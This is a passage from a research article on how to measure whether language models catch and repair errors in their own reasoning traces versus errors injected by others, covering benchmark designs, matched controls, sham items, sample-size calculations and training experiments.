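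Critical prompts, "Are you sure?" and steering towards revision therefore lose correct answers mostly because they move the criterion while sensitivity stays low. These losses don't show that resisting injected errors inherently conflicts with keeping one's own right answers. Even with better sensitivity, checking would take computation, a model that recognised an error might not know the right answer, and a user's instructions could keep it from mentioning the error.

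The distinction also matters for the view that the label decides whether a model uses its checking skill. Tsui's blind spot could come from a stricter criterion for objecting to text in the model's own turn, and a benchmark containing only errors can't rule that out. A stricter criterion can't explain the bias in *Self-Attribution Bias*, though. AUROC doesn't depend on where a model sets its criterion, so the fall in AUROC there means the models had become worse at telling good patches from bad ones.

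## How to measure the two abilities separately

Most existing tests can't distinguish a model that is merely reluctant to object in its own turn from one that is worse at finding its own errors. To tell the three views apart, a study must vary origin and label independently, keep difficulty constant and count false alarms. No published study appears to do all of this for steps in a reasoning trace. *Self-Attribution Bias* came closest, but it used finished patches.

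### What two existing benchmarks cover

*MR-GSM8K* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tests recognition and localisation. A small model, MetaMath-7B, wrote solutions to grade-school problems, and annotators marked 1,428 as correct and 1,571 as incorrect. The tested model reads each solution as a student's work and judges whether it is correct. If not, the model identifies the first wrong step and explains the error.

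Almost half the solutions are correct, so false alarms are easy to see. Llama 3 8B rejected 98.3% of the wrong solutions, but also 96.8% of the right ones. Claude 3 Haiku's readiness to accept a solution depended on the prompt. After it saw three worked examples, two of them with correct solutions, its acceptance of right solutions rose from 70.4% to 99.0%, and its rejection of wrong ones fell from 51.7% to 8.1%. But every error comes from another model and carries the same label, and the tested model never has to repair anything.

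*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced CorrectBench, which tests how well models correct their own errors. It compares accuracy before and after applying 11 correction methods, using about 100 questions from each of seven sets. In a smaller test, using a method without outside tools, Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected 40.8% of its wrong answers and changed 7.5% of its right answers to wrong ones.

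CorrectBench includes no injected errors and doesn't score recognition or localisation. Some of the gains it reports may have little to do with correction. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, Qwen2.5-72B's first answers were right only 9.9% of the time. The questions normally have four options, so guessing would get 25% right. If CorrectBench kept those options, many first answers probably failed for reasons such as format, which a second attempt could fix.

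Combining the two benchmarks doesn't solve the problem. Li and colleagues evaluated GASP with MR-GSM8K and a self-revision test modelled on CorrectBench. Qwen3-8B's score for locating and explaining MetaMath's errors rose from 18.2% to 95.1%, while its self-revision rate rose by only 6.5 points. But the MR-GSM8K score, like recoverability, covers only problems the model reliably solved, so the contrast can't show that the errors' origin made the difference.

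### Finding the first wrong step

A better test starts with the model's own errors, so researchers need to know where each one begins. An error can become visible only after the step that caused it. Suppose a model solving the pencil problem writes "24 × 7 = 158" and then "240 + 158 = 398". The error is in the first line, but a checker might flag only the second, where the addition is correct but the total doesn't match 17 × 24.

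If researchers marked 398 as the first error, they would test whether the model could fix a line that follows correctly from the line before. Redoing the addition would only give 398 again. The model's failure would then look like a weakness in catching its own errors, when the researchers had actually marked the wrong line.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, propose a method for tracing an error back to its source:

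1. A language model checks whether each step follows from the problem and the earlier steps, and whether it provides a sound basis for the next step.
2. If a step passes the first check but fails the second, the model splits that step and the next into smaller ones and checks again.
3. The model lists up to five steps where the error could have started, rewrites each one and tests whether the rewritten step passes both checks.
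4. It uses these results to choose the most likely source.

The method was tested on 400 GSM8K solutions in which people had marked the first error. With Qwen2.5-72B as the checker, it found the first error in 76.8% of faulty solutions, compared with 71.0% for a method that only checks forwards. But it passed only 90.7% of sound solutions, compared with 97.4% for the forward method. With three other checkers, the gain on faulty solutions was between zero and two percentage points. The advantage was clearer when errors could carry through more steps. On the longest of a set of structured sums, the method scored 56.5% and the forward method 46.6%.

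Even the best checker missed the first error in about a fifth of the faulty GSM8K solutions, and on medical reasoning the method found at most 42% of first errors. The method is therefore too unreliable for an evaluation meant to detect differences of a few points. It could suggest candidate errors for people to make the final decision on, as they did for MR-GSM8K. For arithmetic, a program can check each step exactly.

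### Errors the model fixed midway

A first wrong step doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. A model may write 398, notice the slip two lines later and finish with the correct answer, 350. Subhnil and colleagues point out that in traces that revise earlier work, the first faulty step may not be the one that makes the answer wrong. A slip that the model usually fixes only slightly lowers its chance of answering correctly.

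For a test of self-correction, the slips that a model fixed are as important as those it left standing. If researchers collect only traces with wrong answers, they discard the successes. Suppose a model makes 100 slips. Half are easy to notice, and it fixes 90% of them. The other half are hard, and it fixes 30%. Its true correction rate is 60%. The 40 slips left standing consist of 5 easy ones and 35 hard ones. If the model gets a fresh chance at only those 40, its expected correction rate is

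$$\frac{5 \times 0.9 + 35 \times 0.3}{40} = 37.5\%$$

The study should therefore look for wrong steps in all traces, including those that end with the right answer. For each trace with an error, researchers would cut the text right after the first wrong step, as Wu and colleagues did, and have the model continue from there several times. The model would face the same task as in the original trace because the tokens before the cut are unchanged.

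### Matching own and injected errors

The injected errors have to be as hard for the model to catch as its own. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Gemma's responses to different kinds of wrong answer showed that an error's plausibility alone can greatly change the result.

The closest match keeps everything before the error the same. Researchers take the text up to the point where the tested model went wrong and have another model of similar accuracy continue from there, repeating this until it makes a mistake on the same step. If the tested model wrote "240 + 168 = 398" and the other model wrote "240 + 168 = 418", the two versions differ only in the wrong number. If both wrote 398, the versions are identical, so the pair can't show whether the error's origin matters.

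As a second comparison, researchers can take an error from one of the tested model's own attempts and insert it at the same step of another attempt, where the earlier working is correct but worded differently. Wu and colleagues suggest that natural errors are hard to correct because they depend on their context. If so, the model should catch the error more often in the new attempt than in the original.

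If the other model doesn't make a mistake on the same step, researchers can look for an injected error on a different step of equal difficulty. To measure difficulty, they can have the tested model write each step about 20 times, starting from correct working, and count how often it goes wrong. They should exclude the attempt that supplied the error, because they chose it for being wrong. The new attempts also show whether the model tends to repeat the same mistake. In *Verification Mirage*, when models answered a medical question again without seeing their wrong answer, they gave the same or a compatible answer 79.0% of the time.

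When close matches are scarce, a crossed design can help. In *Verification Mirage*, six models each judged wrong answers from all six, without knowing who had written them. In simplified form, the analysis was

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{accept})}{1-P(\text{accept})} = \alpha_{\text{judge}} + \gamma_{\text{author}} + \delta \cdot [\text{judge} = \text{author}]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the judge's general leniency, $\gamma$ is how convincing the author's errors are to judges on average, and $\delta$ is the additional effect of a model judging its own errors. The odds of acceptance were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high for a model's own errors. A judge that accepts half of comparable errors by others would therefore accept about 70% to 90% of its own. But because $\gamma$ is an average over judges, matching on the same step is still the better control for a particular model's weak points.

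### Changing only the label

Researchers should place each error once in the model's turn and once in the user's. In the first version, they can end the model's turn after the error and add a user message that contains only a request to continue. In the second, the user's message contains the reasoning with the error and ends with the same request. The model therefore starts a new reply in both versions, which keeps the position the same. A third version can leave the model's turn open after the error, as in ordinary work, to show how much position matters.

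Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, controlled the wording even more tightly by comparing prompts that were identical, including spacing, except for the line naming the answer's author. Averaged over 40 model versions, answers labelled as the model's own got ratings 0.105 points higher on a seven-point scale. But in their correction test, all 34 versions corrected every wrong answer under both labels. The errors were too easy to correct for the test to reveal any difference, so researchers should run a trial first to check that correction rates are well above 0% and well below 100%.

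Some answers also change for reasons unrelated to the label. When Satla and Nagaraj renamed the options in 50 multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o changed its answer to 11 of them. It also changed four answers when given an identical prompt. Repeating some prompts unchanged would give the new test a similar baseline.

Many closed models don't allow prefills, so outside researchers would have to run the full test mainly on open models. If a service accepts edited earlier turns, researchers could still use the version with closed turns, but that version wouldn't test errors inside hidden reasoning.

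### Putting correct text back

Every item also needs a sham version, in which researchers cut the trace at the same place but insert a correct step, such as "240 + 168 = 408" for the pencil problem. If the model's output rejects that step, researchers count it as a false alarm.

Without the sham version, a change in criterion can look like a change in ability. Suppose a model objects to 70% of wrong steps and 10% of correct steps in the user's turn, but only 40% of wrong steps and 2% of correct steps in its own. Then $d'$ is about 1.8 in both cases, so the label makes the model more reluctant to object but no worse at telling wrong steps from right ones. Someone who looked only at the wrong steps would conclude that the label had a large effect on the model's ability to find errors.

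The sham version also measures any harm from the insertion itself. Even von Recum and colleagues' paraphrases, which were meant to be harmless, lowered accuracy. If correct text from another model also lowers accuracy, the study shouldn't count that loss as a failure to resist errors.

### Four scores for each continuation

Recognition, localisation, repair and the final answer need separate scores, because a model can succeed at one and fail at another. These are four ways a model could continue from "240 + 168 = 398":

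| What the model does next | Recognition | Localisation | Repair | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says the sum should be 408 and subtracts 58 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 350 |
| Subtracts 58 from 408 without comment | No | No | Yes | 350 |
| Says the sum is wrong, then writes 398 again | Yes | Yes | No | 340 |
| Says 24 × 7 is wrong and changes it to 158 | Yes | No | No | 340 |

Wu and colleagues scored only the two steps after the error and didn't penalise needless corrections. Two steps are enough for models trained to correct errors in a fixed format, but a reasoning model may return to a mistake much later, so scoring should cover the whole continuation.

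A "no" for recognition means only that the model didn't mention the error. Asking the model afterwards whether the working contains a mistake would help to show whether it had noticed the error, as long as researchers ask the same question about the sham versions.

### A worked example

Suppose the study produces these invented repair rates, with own and injected errors matched for difficulty:

| | Error in the model's turn | Error in the user's turn |
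|---|---|---|
| Own error | 30% | 40% |
| Injected error | 50% | 80% |

The effect of label is the average gain from moving an error to the user's turn:

$$\frac{(40-30)+(80-50)}{2} = 20 \text{ points}$$

The effect of origin is the average advantage for injected errors under the same label:

$$\frac{(50-30)+(80-40)}{2} = 30 \text{ points}$$

The interaction is the difference between the two gains from relabelling:

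$$(80-50)-(40-30) = 20 \text{ points}$$

In their simplest forms, the three views predict different patterns:

| View | Own, model's turn | Own, user's turn | Injected, model's turn | Injected, user's turn | Label effect | Origin effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One skill | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One skill that depends on the label | 40 | 80 | 40 | 80 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
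| Two problems | 40 | 40 | 80 | 80 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

The invented results fit none of these exactly. The label matters, but it can't explain why the model repairs more injected errors than errors of its own in the same turn. The interaction means that relabelling helps less with the model's own errors, perhaps because many of them come from missing knowledge. An interaction in the opposite direction would resemble the patch results in *Self-Attribution Bias*, where the label mattered mainly for the model's own work.

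Adding errors at random steps would show how much matching changes the result. Suppose the model repairs 85% of those errors when they are in its own turn, compared with 30% of the errors it makes itself. The usual comparison would then show a gap of 55 points. Matching would remove 35 of those points and leave 20. If matching removed the whole gap, the one-skill view could explain it by difficulty alone.

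### How many errors the test needs

Small samples can reveal only large effects. With $n$ independent items and a rate $p$, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At a rate of 50%, 30 tasks give a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. *The Self-Correction Illusion* used 30 tasks per combination, which is enough to detect its largest effects but not a difference of 5 or 10 points. The margin is about 10 points for the 100 questions in each part of CorrectBench and 3 points for the 1,000 problems in each of Wu and colleagues' tests.

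To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\delta$ between two conditions, a study needs roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

items in each. For a 5-point difference near 50%, that is about 1,570. The label effect combines two cells on each side, so about 785 items per cell would be enough, and the same is true of the origin effect. A 5-point interaction is harder to detect and needs about 3,140 per cell.

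Using the same problems in every cell reduces the number of items needed. If the results for an item under two labels have a correlation of 0.5, comparing the two labels takes half as many items. Extra continuations from the same error make that error's score more precise, but they can't replace a wider range of errors.

Collecting the model's own errors takes the most work. A model that is right 95% of the time would need about 31,400 attempts to produce 1,570 wrong answers. Including errors that the model corrected would reduce the number of attempts needed, but someone would have to find those errors.

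### Training on one kind of error and testing on both

Even a complete table of scores describes a model at only one point in its training, so a training experiment could test more directly whether improving one ability also improves the other. Researchers would train one copy of a model on its own errors and another on injected errors, using the same problems, rewards and amount of training. Both copies would see an equal share of correct steps, so that neither could succeed by objecting to everything. A control copy would get the same amount of reinforcement learning on problems with no errors inserted.

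The model's own errors will change during training, so researchers would need to collect new ones regularly. For testing, they would need one set of the model's errors collected before training, so that every copy takes the same test, and another collected from each copy afterwards, to measure how well it handles the mistakes it still makes.

Suppose the copies improve by these invented amounts on the shared test:

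| Training | Gain on own errors (points) | Gain on injected errors (points) |
|---|---|---|
| On own errors | 20 | 15 |
| On injected errors | 5 | 30 |
| On undisturbed problems | 4 | 4 |

After the control's gains are subtracted, training a model on its own errors adds 16 points on own errors and 11 on injected ones, so 69% of the benefit transfers. Training on injected errors adds 26 points on injected errors but only 1 on own errors, so 4% transfers. The one-skill view predicts substantial transfer in both directions, while the two-problem view predicts little in either. A result like this would suggest that practice on own errors teaches something more general than practice on injected ones.

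If the label is what matters, both kinds of training should improve scores much more in the model's own turn, where it had not been using its checking skill, than in the user's turn, where it already was.

Existing studies cover parts of this experiment. GASP resembles the training on injected errors but has no control, and the self-judgement training by Chen and colleagues resembles the training on own errors. Their results can't fill in the table, because GASP trains models to continue from a faulty step, while the self-judgement training has them judge finished solutions. A fair comparison would have to use the same exercise for both kinds of error.
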